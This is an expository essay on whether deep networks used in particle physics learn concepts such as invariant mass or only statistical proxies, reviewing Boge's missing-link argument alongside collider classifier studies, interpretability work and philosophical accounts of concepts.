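# Do deep networks learn concepts or only correlations among numbers? The argument from missing links between concepts

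## The claim, and what it counts as a concept

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer program fits to data. Physicists use such networks to sort records of particle collisions, predict how a pendulum or a planet will move, and replace slow simulations. Their success sometimes seems to depend on a quantity that nobody supplied, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before any detector could register it. People who work with these systems then tend to say that the network has discovered mass or learned the concept of it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true.

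In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2024) argues that the networks in question have learned "statistical correlations among numbers" and no concepts. His reasons are that they probably lack the links between mass and the other concepts a physicist uses with it, such as particle and scatter, and that we should expect them to link mass to meaningless patterns in the data.

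He is firmer about particular networks than about the general principle. He calls it "utterly implausible" that a network for classifying collisions had literally developed the concept of mass, but he urges caution on whether deep networks as such have concepts and says he has not settled the matter. The journal *Synthese* accepted his article in November 2023, and even then he allowed that networks with several kinds of input, such as text and images together, might soon make it much easier to defend attributing concepts to deep networks.

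The question matters to physicists because, as Boge and de Regt point out in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, scientists understand a domain through theories and models, which rely on concepts. If a network found a useful concept that no physicist has, physicists would have successful predictions that they could not understand. Boge and de Regt write as if networks could have concepts, to keep the philosophy of mind out of their chapter. They note, however, that one of them thinks networks merely emulate the acquisition of concepts, and that another philosopher, Tim Räz, was more hopeful in 2023.

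That worry remains even if networks have no concepts. Boge calls it the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. In the reversed case, the network really has found something in the data that holds up on new data, and no human has a concept for it. If the network has no concept for it either, it probably cannot communicate the finding in any sensible way, which leaves the physicists worse off than if it had the concept.

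### How a network learns

Our example is sorting particle collisions. At a collider such as the one at CERN in Geneva, physicists smash protons together and record the electrical signals that the debris leaves in a detector. Software turns each collision, or event, into a list of numbers, and further processing turns that list into the momenta and angles of the particles that reached the detector. Physicists call these momenta and angles the low-level data. They usually use them to compute other quantities, such as the mass of a particle that existed only for an instant between the collision and the detection.

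The network's input is one such list, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. In the first layer each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function $g$, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero:

$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big).$$

The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, their units are called hidden units, and a network with several hidden layers is called deep. The output here is a single number between 0 and 1, which physicists read as the probability that the event contained the particle they are looking for.

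At the start the weights are random and the outputs worthless. Training changes that. The physicists prepare many simulated events, and because they wrote the simulation they know which of them contain the particle; those get the label 1 ("signal") and the rest get the label 0 ("background"). A loss function then measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. One simple choice is the average squared difference over $N$ events,

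$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f_\theta(x_n) - y_n\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together, $f_\theta(x_n)$ for the network's output on event $n$ and $y_n$ for its label. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times. In the technical literature "learning" means this procedure and nothing further.

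The training labels distinguish signal from background, and the inputs are momenta and angles. Neither includes the mass of the decayed particle, so if a hidden unit ends up tracking that mass, it does so because this helped reduce the loss. A physicist writing an equation for a pendulum decides that $k$ stands for the stiffness of the spring, but as Boge stresses, nobody decides what a given weight in a network stands for. Researchers can only look for matches between activations and quantities they already have names for. Computer scientists call the functions that hidden units compute "features", but Boge and de Regt observe that this word already suggests that each number corresponds to a property the network has abstracted from the data.

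### Three readings of "the network learned mass"

The sentence can make three claims of very different strength, and an experiment that supports one of them may be silent on the others.

1. Information about mass can be read from the data or from the activations.
2. Something inside the network does the work that the concept of mass would do in this task.
3. The network has the concept of mass.

Something can contain information about a quantity without having a concept of it. A list of the side lengths of rectangular fields contains information about their areas, which can be calculated by multiplying, but the list has no concept of area. Collider data contain information about mass in the same way. The claim is a little more interesting when a network's activations contain this information in a simple form, such as one hidden unit that rises and falls with the mass. Even then, the network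 might not use that unit, because the later layers might give it a weight close to zero, and the output would be nearly the same without it.

The claim that something functions as a concept is causal, so researchers can test it by intervening. They can remove the information about mass from the data, or set the relevant units to zero, and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If it does, its success depended on what they removed. Unlike altering the data, setting units to zero also shows which part of the network performs this function.

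Having a concept involves being able to use it for more than one task. Someone who has the concept of mass can use it to sort collisions, and also to reason about what a heavy particle may decay into or what would change if the particle were lighter. Boge accepts the causal claim for the physics networks he discusses, and builds his own positive account on it, but he denies that those networks possess the concepts. How significant that denial is depends on how much one thinks having a concept requires.

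### A modest account of concepts

With a demanding enough definition the dispute is over before it begins. Donald Davidson, for one, held that no creature can have thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of another, which rules out every animal without language. Boge sees little interest in shutting networks out by fiat in this way, and so he looks for an account modest enough for dogs and parrots to meet. (He has a second line of doubt, from the lack of evidence that present networks are conscious, on which the argument from missing links does not depend.)

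An account of concepts can also require too little. Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, describes a view on which having the concept of X is just being able to tell X from everything else and to respond in the same way each time. On this view, very simple organisms with rigid patterns of behaviour have concepts, and so does any accurate classifier. A useful account here has to require more than this view but less than Davidson's, and Boge takes his from two sources.

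Philosophers since at least Descartes have tied concepts closely to language, while psychologists attribute them to many animals. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) finds a common core in what she calls systematicity: the parts of a thought can be separated and recombined. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. Because its behaviour towards the second dog varies, its representation of that dog cannot simply be the representation of a threat. Nor is "threat" tied to either dog, since it responds to both as threats at times. It is natural to say that the dog represents two individuals and two ways of being, and can combine them in different ways.

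As well as allowing recombination, a concept must be somewhat independent of the stimulus, unlike a reflex. The animal must be able to use the representation when the thing itself is absent. Camp notes that a wide range of animals can represent what is available at a distant place and travel there by a route they have never taken.

The other source, *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (Newen and Bartels, 2007), draws on the case of a real animal, an African grey parrot named Alex. The biologist Irene Pepperberg studied him for some thirty years. She taught him words for objects, colours, shapes and materials, then showed him things and asked what colour an object was, or in what respect two objects were the same or different. Some of the objects were new to him, and some of the same-or-different questions involved colours not previously used in the test. According to Battaglino,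 he answered with about 80 per cent accuracy.

From this case, Newen and Bartels draw several conditions for having a concept. The animal must represent the same property in different objects, and it must represent other properties of the same object. Its representations must also be fairly stable and independent of the immediate stimulus. Alex shows this independence when he answers questions. If he is looking at a red wooden square, he gives one answer when asked for the colour and another when asked for the shape, although he sees the same thing both times. His response therefore depends on the question as well as the object.

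The condition that matters most for the argument about networks is what Newen and Bartels call a minimal semantic net. They hold that nobody can have exactly one concept. To have the concept red, Alex needs at least one contrasting concept of the same kind, such as green. He also needs at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as round and square, which can combine with the colours but not with each other. A thing can be red and round, for example, but not round and square. Part of having the concept red is treating it as belonging to the dimension of colour and not to that of shape. An animal that could only sort things into red and not-red would have none of this structure.

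A collie called Rico learned the names of about 200 objects. As Battaglino explains, Newen and Bartels count this as an ability to identify particular objects, which does not show that Rico could place them in general categories. Grouping stimuli that look alike, such as everything with a beak, is not enough for having a concept either. Alex's same-or-different answers required more, because he had to compare objects in one respect and disregard the others.

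Nobody can directly observe whether an animal has such a net. For Newen and Bartels, an animal meets the conditions if attributing the abilities to it is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. Attributing a concept therefore always involves comparing explanations. Boge relies on this when he argues that if correlations explain a network's behaviour equally well, attributing concepts to the network explains nothing further.

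Drawing on these sources, he adopts a modest notion of a concept as a fairly stable, revisable representation that has content and helps explain what its owner can do. By "content" he means that the representation specifies a way the world could be, but may not be. Stability means that Camp's dog applies the same concept of threat to one animal on Monday and another on Tuesday; otherwise there would be nothing to recombine.

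Boge explains revisability mostly as plasticity, the capacity of a concept to grow richer through new links to other concepts. He borrows an example from Gadi Singer, a vice president at Intel Labs. Students who sign up for a first class on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics". Their concept grows richer as they learn about prions, the effects of diabetes on certain immune cells and so on. The things they link it to must themselves have meaning. If they happened to imagine random flashes of light whenever they heard the word "epigenetics", the flashes would not enrich the concept. Both of Boge's reasons for denying concepts to the physics networks rest on this standard, since a link to the concept of a particle would enrich a representation of mass, but a link to a smudge in the data would not.

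### Functional concept proxies

Even if the networks have no concepts, something in them functions like one, and Boge coins a term for it using the word "proxy". A proxy ordinarily replaces something for limited purposes. If you name someone as your proxy in a company decision, that person's vote counts as yours, but they do not take over your other duties there. Statisticians similarly use the word for a variable they can measure that correlates imperfectly with one they cannot.

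Boge's definition keeps this limitation. Let $T$ be a set of tasks, such as sorting simulated collisions into signal and background. Something in a system is a functional concept proxy relative to $T$ if it meets two conditions:

- in every task in $T$ it plays all the causal roles that a concept would play;
- in some task $t'$ outside $T$ it does not.

"Functional" refers to the causal roles. A person's concept of a dog contributes to what she says when she sees a dog and to her expectation that it may respond to "sit". A proxy for that concept would have to play the same roles within $T$. The proxy could be a single hidden unit, a whole layer or a pattern of activations spread over many layers. Researchers need not be able to locate it, as long as the system's performance gives them reason to suppose it is there.

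The first condition corresponds to the second reading of "the network learned mass", which concerns what the network uses to succeed at the task, and experiments on that task can support it. The second condition separates a proxy from a concept, and testing it requires looking at a different task, or at least arguing about what would happen in one. In Boge's picture, the missing links show up when the task is changed so that the connection between mass and decay matters, because the network then fails where a physicist would not. The definition also allows for further tasks in which a network succeeds by using its proxies and no human succeeds with the concepts now available, so proxies are not always inferior.

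Boge deliberately sets a low bar for having a functional concept proxy. A referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have one for "person". Boge answers that it presumably would, but only because its makers built it that way. He says the same of a statistical model in which someone has included a term for socio-economic status. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody put in.

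## Networks that classify particle collisions

The example of a network that learns mass without being given it comes from two studies of simulated collisions, from 2014 and 2017. Judging them requires a little physics, mainly how physicists calculate the mass of a particle that no detector registered.

### From momenta to mass

The protons that collide in CERN's Large Hadron Collider are made of smaller particles called quarks and gluons. In a violent collision, a quark or gluon from one proton interacts with one from the other. The two may scatter, which means that they fly apart in new directions, perhaps as different particles. Sometimes the interaction produces a heavy particle that decays almost immediately, meaning that lighter particles replace it. For example, a Z boson can decay into two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron and live long enough to cross the detector.

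Each quark or gluon turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet, before it reaches the detector. Neutrinos escape undetected, but physicists can infer how much momentum they carried at right angles to the beam. The protons had no momentum in those directions before the collision, so the total must still be zero afterwards, and undetected particles must have carried any momentum that is missing.

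A decay preserves energy and momentum. The decay products therefore carry, between them, the energy and momentum of the particle that is gone, and its mass follows from these:

$$m^2 = (E_1 + E_2)^2 - |\mathbf{p}_1 + \mathbf{p}_2|^2.$$

Here $E$ stands for energy and $\mathbf{p}$ for momentum, in units that make the speed of light equal to 1, so that physicists can give masses, energies and momenta all in GeV (a proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV). They call $m$ the invariant mass, because observers moving at different speeds measure different energies but calculate the same $m$. If the two products are so light that the energy of each nearly equals its momentum, most terms cancel and leave

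$$m^2 \approx 2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

Two muons of 45.6 GeV each, flying back to back, have an invariant mass $m$ of 91.2 GeV, because the cosine of 180 degrees is −1 and so $m^2 = 4 \times 45.6^2$. Muons of 60 and 70 GeV at an angle of about 89.4 degrees have nearly the same invariant mass, since the cosine is about 0.01 and $m^2$ is about 8,312. Either pair could come from a Z boson, whose mass is 91.19 GeV. If the two 45.6 GeV muons flew apart at 60 degrees instead, their invariant mass would be only 45.6 GeV. A classifier that adds up its inputs with fixed weights cannot reproduce this relationship, because the effect of the angle depends on the energies.

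A single muon pair at 91.2 GeV does not prove that there was a Z boson, since other processes also produce muon pairs with that mass. The evidence comes from many events, in which pairs from Z bosons form a narrow peak and other pairs spread out smoothly. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) shows this muon-pair spectrum for real collisions, although the paper is mainly about ShellFlow, a network that generates collisions.

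One more quantity matters below. Rapidity measures how strongly a particle moves along the beam. With $p_z$ for the momentum in the beam direction, it is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{E+p_z}{E-p_z}.$$

A light particle's rapidity depends only on its angle to the beam. It is 0 at right angles, about 0.9 at 45 degrees and about 2.4 at 10 degrees, and it is negative for particles going the other way.

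### Sorting collisions with and without the physicists' variables

In the early 2010s, physicists usually computed variables such as invariant mass themselves and gave them to a fairly simple classifier. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, tested whether a deep network could manage without these variables, using two simulated searches for hypothetical particles.

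In the first, the signal is a heavy neutral Higgs boson that decays into a W boson and a charged Higgs boson. The charged Higgs decays into another W and the light Higgs boson already known from experiments, which in turn decays into two bottom quarks. The background is a pair of top quarks, each of which decays into a W and a bottom quark. Both processes end with two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so physicists tell them apart by the heavy particles that existed in between, which they look for by computing invariant masses. In the signal, for example, the two bottom-quark jets together should have the mass of the light Higgs boson.

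Baldi and colleagues trained each classifier on three versions of the input. The low-level version had 21 numbers: momenta, angles, the missing sideways momentum and a tag for jets that probably came from bottom quarks. The high-level version had seven invariant masses computed from these numbers, and the third version had both sets. The deep network had five layers, with 300 units in each hidden layer. They compared it with a shallow network, which had one hidden layer, and a boosted decision tree, which adds up the outputs of many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to the errors of the ones before.

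The second search was for particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory in which the known particles have undiscovered partners. The signal is a pair of charged supersymmetric particles, each of which decays into a W boson and an invisible particle, and the background is a pair of W bosons. In both cases the detector registers two electrons or muons and some missing momentum. Too much escapes detection for physicists to reconstruct the mass of the intermediate particles, so they have devised substitute quantities, which served as the high-level input.

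The results below are given as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen signal event higher than a randomly chosen background event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Search | Classifier | Low-level | High-level | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | Boosted decision tree | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Higgs | Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
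| Higgs | Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Supersymmetry | Boosted decision tree | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Supersymmetry | Shallow network | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| Supersymmetry | Deep network | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.876 |
| Supersymmetry | Deep network with dropout | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.879 |

In the Higgs search, the simpler classifiers did much better with the seven masses than with the momenta, and better still with both. The deep network reached 0.880 with the momenta alone, and adding the masses raised this only to 0.885. Its advantage over the shallow network was large in practice. With 100 signal events among about 1,000 background events, the expected significance was 4.9 standard deviations for the deep network using only momenta and 3.7 for the shallow network using every input. Physicists conventionally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

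Because the scores of 0.880 and 0.885 are nearly equal, Baldi and colleagues suggest that deep networks automatically discover the insight contained in the masses. The effect of depth fits this suggestion. On the low-level input, going from three layers to six raised the score from 0.836 to 0.888, while a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, which has about as many weights as the five-layer network, reached only 0.790. On the seven masses, extra layers made almost no difference. So depth helps when the network still has to build useful combinations of the measured numbers.

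It is harder to tell whether those combinations are masses. The seven masses are functions of the low-level data, so supplying them adds no information and only saves the network some computation. A network that hardly benefits from them might compute them internally, or it might compute other functions that sort the events equally well. Either way, it must compute something besides the masses, since the deep network scored only 0.800 when given the masses alone.

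For further evidence, Baldi and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to reject 90 per cent of the background, then examined the events it accepted. The shallow network given the seven masses mostly accepted events with masses close to those expected of the signal. The deep network given momenta accepted such events too, along with many with masses further from those values. They think the deep network had probably found both the region physicists know about and some ways of picking out signal outside it. This analysis still compares only outputs, and they note that the inside of a neural network is notoriously hard to decipher.

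The supersymmetry result gives the idea much less support. The deep network's advantage is about one percentage point even with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off half the units in the top hidden layer. The boosted decision tree and the plain shallow network both did slightly better with the raw momenta than with the physicists' variables. Those variables seem to add little, so a high score on the momenta is not evidence that the network has rediscovered them.

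### Flattening the mass

If a network uses mass to separate signal from background, it should fail to separate them once their masses no longer differ. Data planing is based on this idea. *What is the Machine Learning?* (Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, 2017) took the procedure from an earlier study of jets and named it after the way a carpenter smooths a board. Physicists choose a variable, make a histogram of it for each class and weight each event in inverse proportion to the height of its bar. An event with weight 3 counts as three events in training.

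Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 signal events and 100 background events fall into three mass ranges:

| Mass | Signal events | Weight | Weighted total | Background events | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Middle | 80 | 0.375 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| High | 10 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Before the weighting, an event in the middle mass range was more likely to be signal than background. Afterwards, the two are equally common in every range. The weighting leaves each event's momenta unchanged, so one could still compute its mass, but the mass is no longer evidence for either class.

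Other differences between signal and background survive planing. Suppose that in the middle range the electron flies closer to the beam than the positron in 60 of the 80 signal events but in 15 of the 30 background events. All signal events in that range have the same weight, so the proportions are still three quarters and one half after planing, and a network can use the difference.

Chang and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical heavy relative of the Z boson, the Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. The background was electron–positron pairs produced through a photon. The team simulated pairs with invariant masses between 500 and 1,500 GeV and gave the networks the energies and momenta of the electron and the positron. One type of network had three hidden layers of 50 units. The other had no hidden layers, so it could only draw a linear boundary between the classes.

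They considered two versions of the Z′, which differ in how they interact with left-handed and right-handed particles. (A fast particle is left-handed if its spin points opposite to its direction of motion, and right-handed if it points in the same direction.) In the vector version, the Z′ interacts equally with both, as a photon does. The electrons and positrons then emerge in the same pattern of directions as in the background, so the signal and background differ only in invariant mass, which peaks for the signal and falls smoothly for the background. After planing in mass, the deep network scored 0.494 and the linear one 0.506, about the same as random guessing.

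In the left-handed version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, and the electron tends to follow the direction of the incoming quark. Since quarks in a proton usually carry more momentum than antiquarks, the electron tends to end up nearer to the beam than the positron. Planing in mass does not remove this tendency, and the networks still scored about 0.626. Because the linear network did as well as the deep one, the remaining evidence had to be roughly a linear function of the inputs. Chang and colleagues identified it as the difference between the absolute rapidities of the electron and positron, $|y_{e^-}| - |y_{e^+}|$. When they planed in both mass and this difference, the scores fell to 0.532 for the deep network and 0.524 for the linear one. They leave open whether the small remainder comes from physics or from dividing the data into bins.

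According to their paper, Chang and colleagues removed the information in this experiment before training, whereas Boge describes it as removed afterwards. They planed the data, trained new networks on the planed events and scored them on planed events as well. The drop from the original score is therefore a difference between networks. It measures how much the mass contributes to telling these two classes apart, for any network that might learn to do so, but doesn't show what the first network had computed.

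In the vector version, scoring the first network on planed data would not have shown whether it relied on mass. Signal and background have the same distribution once mass is flat, so any function of the momenta would score 0.5, even one that had never tracked mass. The test would have been informative in the left-handed version, because a network that relied only on mass would drop to 0.5, while one that also used the rapidities could stay above it.

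The vector version does support a conclusion about the original network, but by a different argument. The best ranking orders events by how many times more probable each is as signal than as background. When the two classes differ only in mass, this ratio depends only on mass. Chang and colleagues found that adding the invariant mass to the inputs hardly improved the deep network, which suggests that its ranking was already close to the best possible. If so, its output must nearly follow that ratio, and something it computes between input and output must serve as a substitute for the mass in this task.

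The network could still be computing something less informative than mass. The ratio is high near the mass of the Z′ and low on both sides, so a network can rank events well by computing only how close each one is to the peak. It would not need to distinguish events far below the peak from events far above it, though a physicist's mass variable does, and the difference would matter for many other purposes.

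### Later work on trained classifiers

Both studies used methods that are now outdated. Physicists have since compared classifiers decision by decision and examined the activations of trained networks, mostly for identifying which particle a jet came from.

Scores are a poor guide to whether two classifiers work alike. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) studied a network that uses pictures of the energy in the detector to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. It scored 0.9531, and a small network given six standard variables, including jet mass, scored 0.9504. They searched 7,545 formulas for the one that agreed best with the picture network on the cases where the two classifiers differed. Adding this formula, which gives extra weight to the most energetic parts of the jet, as a seventh variable raised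 the small network's score to 0.9528, nearly matching the picture network.

They also measured how often the picture network and a classifier using a few variables ranked the same jet higher when given one signal jet and one background jet. The two agreed on 97.1 per cent of pairs, whether the classifier used six variables or seven. A network with 488 such variables agreed with the picture network on 97.8 per cent. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs. Even so, the seventh variable made the scores equal without making the two agree more often, which is a reason for caution about the inference from equal scores in the Higgs search.

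Unlike planing, other methods examine one trained network at a time. *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) expands a classifier's output as a Taylor series in its inputs. The first-order terms show how much the output changes with each input, and the second-order terms show how much it depends on two inputs together. A network that computes something like an energy multiplied by a function of an angle must have this joint dependence. For tasks as complex as those at the Large Hadron Collider, terms up to second order usually capture the properties that matter most.

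In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise jets from top quarks. Its attention heads mix information from different particles in proportions that depend on the particles. For each stage of the network, Rai and Ganguly fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations. After the first attention layer, the probe for jet mass accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mass.

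The network did not have to discover mass on its own, because its inputs included the logarithm of the invariant mass of every pair of particles in the jet. For light particles, the squared mass of the whole jet is the sum of the squared pair masses. A probe on the averaged activations accounted for about 88 per cent even before the first attention layer, when the network had only processed each particle separately. A probe can therefore succeed just because a quantity is easy to work out from the data.

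To find out what the network used, Rai and Ganguly set the outputs of attention heads to zero. With only six of its sixteen heads active, the network scored 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. Three of the six attended mostly to pairs of particles with a large invariant mass. In a top-quark jet, such pairs often come from the decay of a W boson, so Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network had in effect reduced the task to detecting that W. The evidence for this particular set of heads is moderate, because eight of 200 randomly chosen sets of six scored as well or better.

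Rai and Ganguly also came close to testing directly whether the network relies on mass, by setting the pair masses in the input to zero. The attention patterns changed, most of all in heads that had favoured heavy pairs. The effect on classification is unclear, because they treat a rise in the same measure as damage in one of these input experiments and as an improvement in another. The result suggests that the heads use the pair masses they receive, but it gives no reason to think that the network would have calculated them if they had not been supplied.

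Classifiers sometimes respond to patterns that don't come from the physics of the particle they are meant to identify. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a test that adds one faint particle to a jet and varies that particle's momentum. For photons and neutral hadrons, the score of a W-jet classifier changes in a step, which the researchers trace to a threshold in JetClass, a collection of simulated jets. For charged hadrons, the response is flat. The step probably reflects how someone prepared the data and has little to do with W bosons.

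A network may not use all the information that can be read from its activations. In a neighbouring field, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole. They catalogued physical concepts in its activations and checked the catalogue on new data and in repeated analyses. But when they intervened on these activations, the part of the network that estimates a neutrino's direction barely responded. They then trained a new output on the same activations to predict the size of the error in direction, and this output did depend on some of the catalogued features, such as brightness.

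### Which reading the classifiers support

Collision data contain information about mass whether or not anyone trains a network on them. The probes show that such information is also easy to read from the activations of at least one jet classifier, although that classifier received pair masses as input.

The evidence that something inside a network functions as mass is uneven. It is good for the vector Z′, where no other property could produce a near-optimal ranking. It is reasonable for the Higgs search, where depth makes up for the missing variables but nobody identified what the hidden layers computed. The supersymmetry search adds almost no evidence. The researchers did not find and remove the relevant units in any of these cases.

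Both of the older studies tested their networks only on the tasks they had been trained for. Baldi and colleagues fixed the masses of the heavy neutral and charged Higgs bosons at 425 and 325 GeV and tested on events from the same simulation. A physicist looking for a Higgs boson at 600 GeV could use the same formula and look for a peak there instead. A network that had learned only how near an event is to 425 GeV would be of little use for this search, while one that had something closer to the concept of mass might need only slight retraining. The reported scores are compatible with either kind of network, so Boge's conclusion that these networks learned correlations and no concept needs support from his argument about missing links.

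## The missing-link argument, step by step

Boge makes his case about the collider network in a few paragraphs, which rely on points from earlier in his article. Set out in order, the argument is this:

1. Having a concept requires links to other representations that have content, and the ability to gain more such links.
2. The network that sorted the Z′ events had no conception of particles scattering or decaying. Whatever it had for mass therefore lacked links to the concepts particle, scatter and decay.
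3. In a task where those links mattered, it would have failed.
4. It would probably also have responded to meaningless patterns, such as artefacts of the simulation that produced its training data.
5. Statistical correlations explain its success as well as a concept would.
6. So it has a functional concept proxy for mass and not the concept.

If having a concept requires links to other concepts, and the network had no such links, then it lacked the concept. Those two premises are enough for the argument. The imagined failure and the meaningless patterns are ways the lack would show. The point about explanation is meant for someone who still describes the network as having a concept.

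When he introduces the argument, he says the network "quite certainly" had no conception of decay and would "clearly" have failed, but he is less confident when he sums up, saying the links were "likely" missing.

### Did anyone look for the links?

Chang and colleagues measured neither the missing links nor the failure. They studied which variables help to separate two classes of events, and they never gave their networks a different kind of task. Boge infers the missing links from how the network was trained. It received energies and momenta and returned one number, and its loss fell only when it separated signal from background better. Nothing in this training favoured treating an event as one particle turning into two others.

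Failing a task is weak evidence about whether the network links concepts if the network has no way to receive the question or give the answer. For example, a physicist can immediately say that a particle with a mass of 500 GeV cannot decay into two particles of 300 GeV each, because the products cannot have more total mass than the original particle. The network would fail this task because it has no input for the question and no output for the answer. The physicist would fail too if she could receive only lists of momenta and reply only with a number between 0 and 1.

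Other tasks are too easy. If the Z′ decayed into two muons instead of an electron and a positron, the energies and momenta would look almost the same, because these particles are all much lighter than the Z′. The network would sort the events as well as before, without understanding why the change makes no difference.

A fairer test would change the numbers in a way that someone with the concept could handle easily. Suppose the Z′ sometimes decays into an electron, a positron and a photon. A physicist adds the photon's energy and momentum to the sums in the mass formula and looks for a peak in the same place. Researchers could give the trained network extra inputs for the photon, continue its training on the new events, and see whether it needs fewer of them than a network that starts from random weights. If it needed far fewer, that would suggest it had already learned something reusable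 about mass. If it needed at least as many, the imagined failure would have some experimental support.

Boge could reply that whoever attributes a concept has to supply the evidence. He wants positive evidence even to grant that a system has developed a proxy, and nobody has evidence of links in the Z′ network. That position seems reasonable for this network, though it justifies "likely" better than "quite certainly".

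The premise is less secure for networks that classify pictures. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) uses a standard close to Boge's: a network has the meaning of a concept only if it represents some of the inferences that go with it, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. He thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations. One network, trained to label whole scenes, apparently developed units for airplanes because these helped it recognise both airfields and hangars, although "airplane" was not among its labels. In another, a car detector combined detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and describes this kind of learning as conceptual engineering, the philosophers' term for designing and improving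 concepts.

Räz is more careful about which concepts the networks have learned, because researchers identify them from examples. Where people see an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Some methods also choose the best match from a fixed list of concepts, and that match may still be wrong. Likewise, a physicist who compares a hidden unit only with mass, energy and angle will not discover that it follows closeness to the Z′ peak. Boge and de Regt similarly observe that flattening the mass in data planing changes the histograms of other variables so little that someone without the concept of invariant mass might not notice that any information had been lost.

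Boge replies to the car example that windows and wheels are parts of a car and appear in the same picture, so a network can connect them by detecting them together. Decay is not a part of mass, and no group of input numbers depicts it. This connection is more abstract, and he doubts that a network would have made it. He also cites the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued in 1993 that being able to interpret a network in terms of concepts does not show that the network possesses them. Clark wanted to see the network systematically adapt an old skill to a new kind of problem.

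### What is there to link?

A link needs something at both ends, and philosophers disagree about whether any part of a network has content of its own.

Cameron Buckner is one of the optimists. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), he argues that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, perform "transformational abstraction", turning images layer by layer into a form that depends less on irrelevant differences such as position and pose. Photographs of a cup from above and from the side have few pixel values in common, but after enough layers their activations may be similar. Buckner thinks this abstraction explains why the networks succeed in so many domains, and he is willing to call its results conceptualizations.

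Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, objects that composing functions is different from composing meanings. Each layer of a network operates on the output of the layer before, but it does not follow that an early layer has the content "edge" and a later one builds the content "wheel" from it. In his view, a trained network represents its target as a whole and in a highly idealised way. He compares it to lattice gas automata, which simulate a fluid using points on a grid and rules for updating them. These models can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but this doesn't mean that water consists of points on a grid. Similarly, Duede sees no good reason to assign a meaning to a single unit or layer. If the content belongs to the entire network, changing any one weight alters what every unit contributes.

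On this view, the collider network may have no separate item for mass, and so nothing that could have links. Boge's conclusion would then follow for a different reason. But Duede is asking whether the network is a detailed model of its target. He accepts that activation patterns are representations in another sense, because they have identifiable effects on what the network does, and Boge's question about concepts is mostly about such effects. Kieval draws a similar distinction in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. An intervention may show that a network uses information about some property without giving scientists a representation they can reason with. A network could therefore have a concept that is of no use to physicists.

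Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a model represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. By this standard he finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts and very weak evidence that single units represent them. He examines a well-known study of image classifiers that compared the region where a unit was most active with the region people had labelled. Even in the best examples shown, the two regions overlapped in only 30 per cent of their combined area, and the researchers counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was 4 per cent or more. One network had 37 units for airplanes. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on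 average.

These results are compatible with Boge's proxies, which may extend over several layers, but they make missing links harder to establish. Researchers cannot conclude that two concepts are unconnected just because they found no connection between one unit for the first and one unit for the second.

Freiesleben also thinks that networks probably learn some concepts that people do not use. A network might recognise sweaters by a typical texture that people ignore. This possibility is more awkward for Boge, because if the collider network sorted events with a concept that no physicist has, the lack of links to particle and decay would show only that this concept was not mass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, explicitly allows for such concepts. It defines a concept as a coherent unit of information that stays recognisable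 in different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

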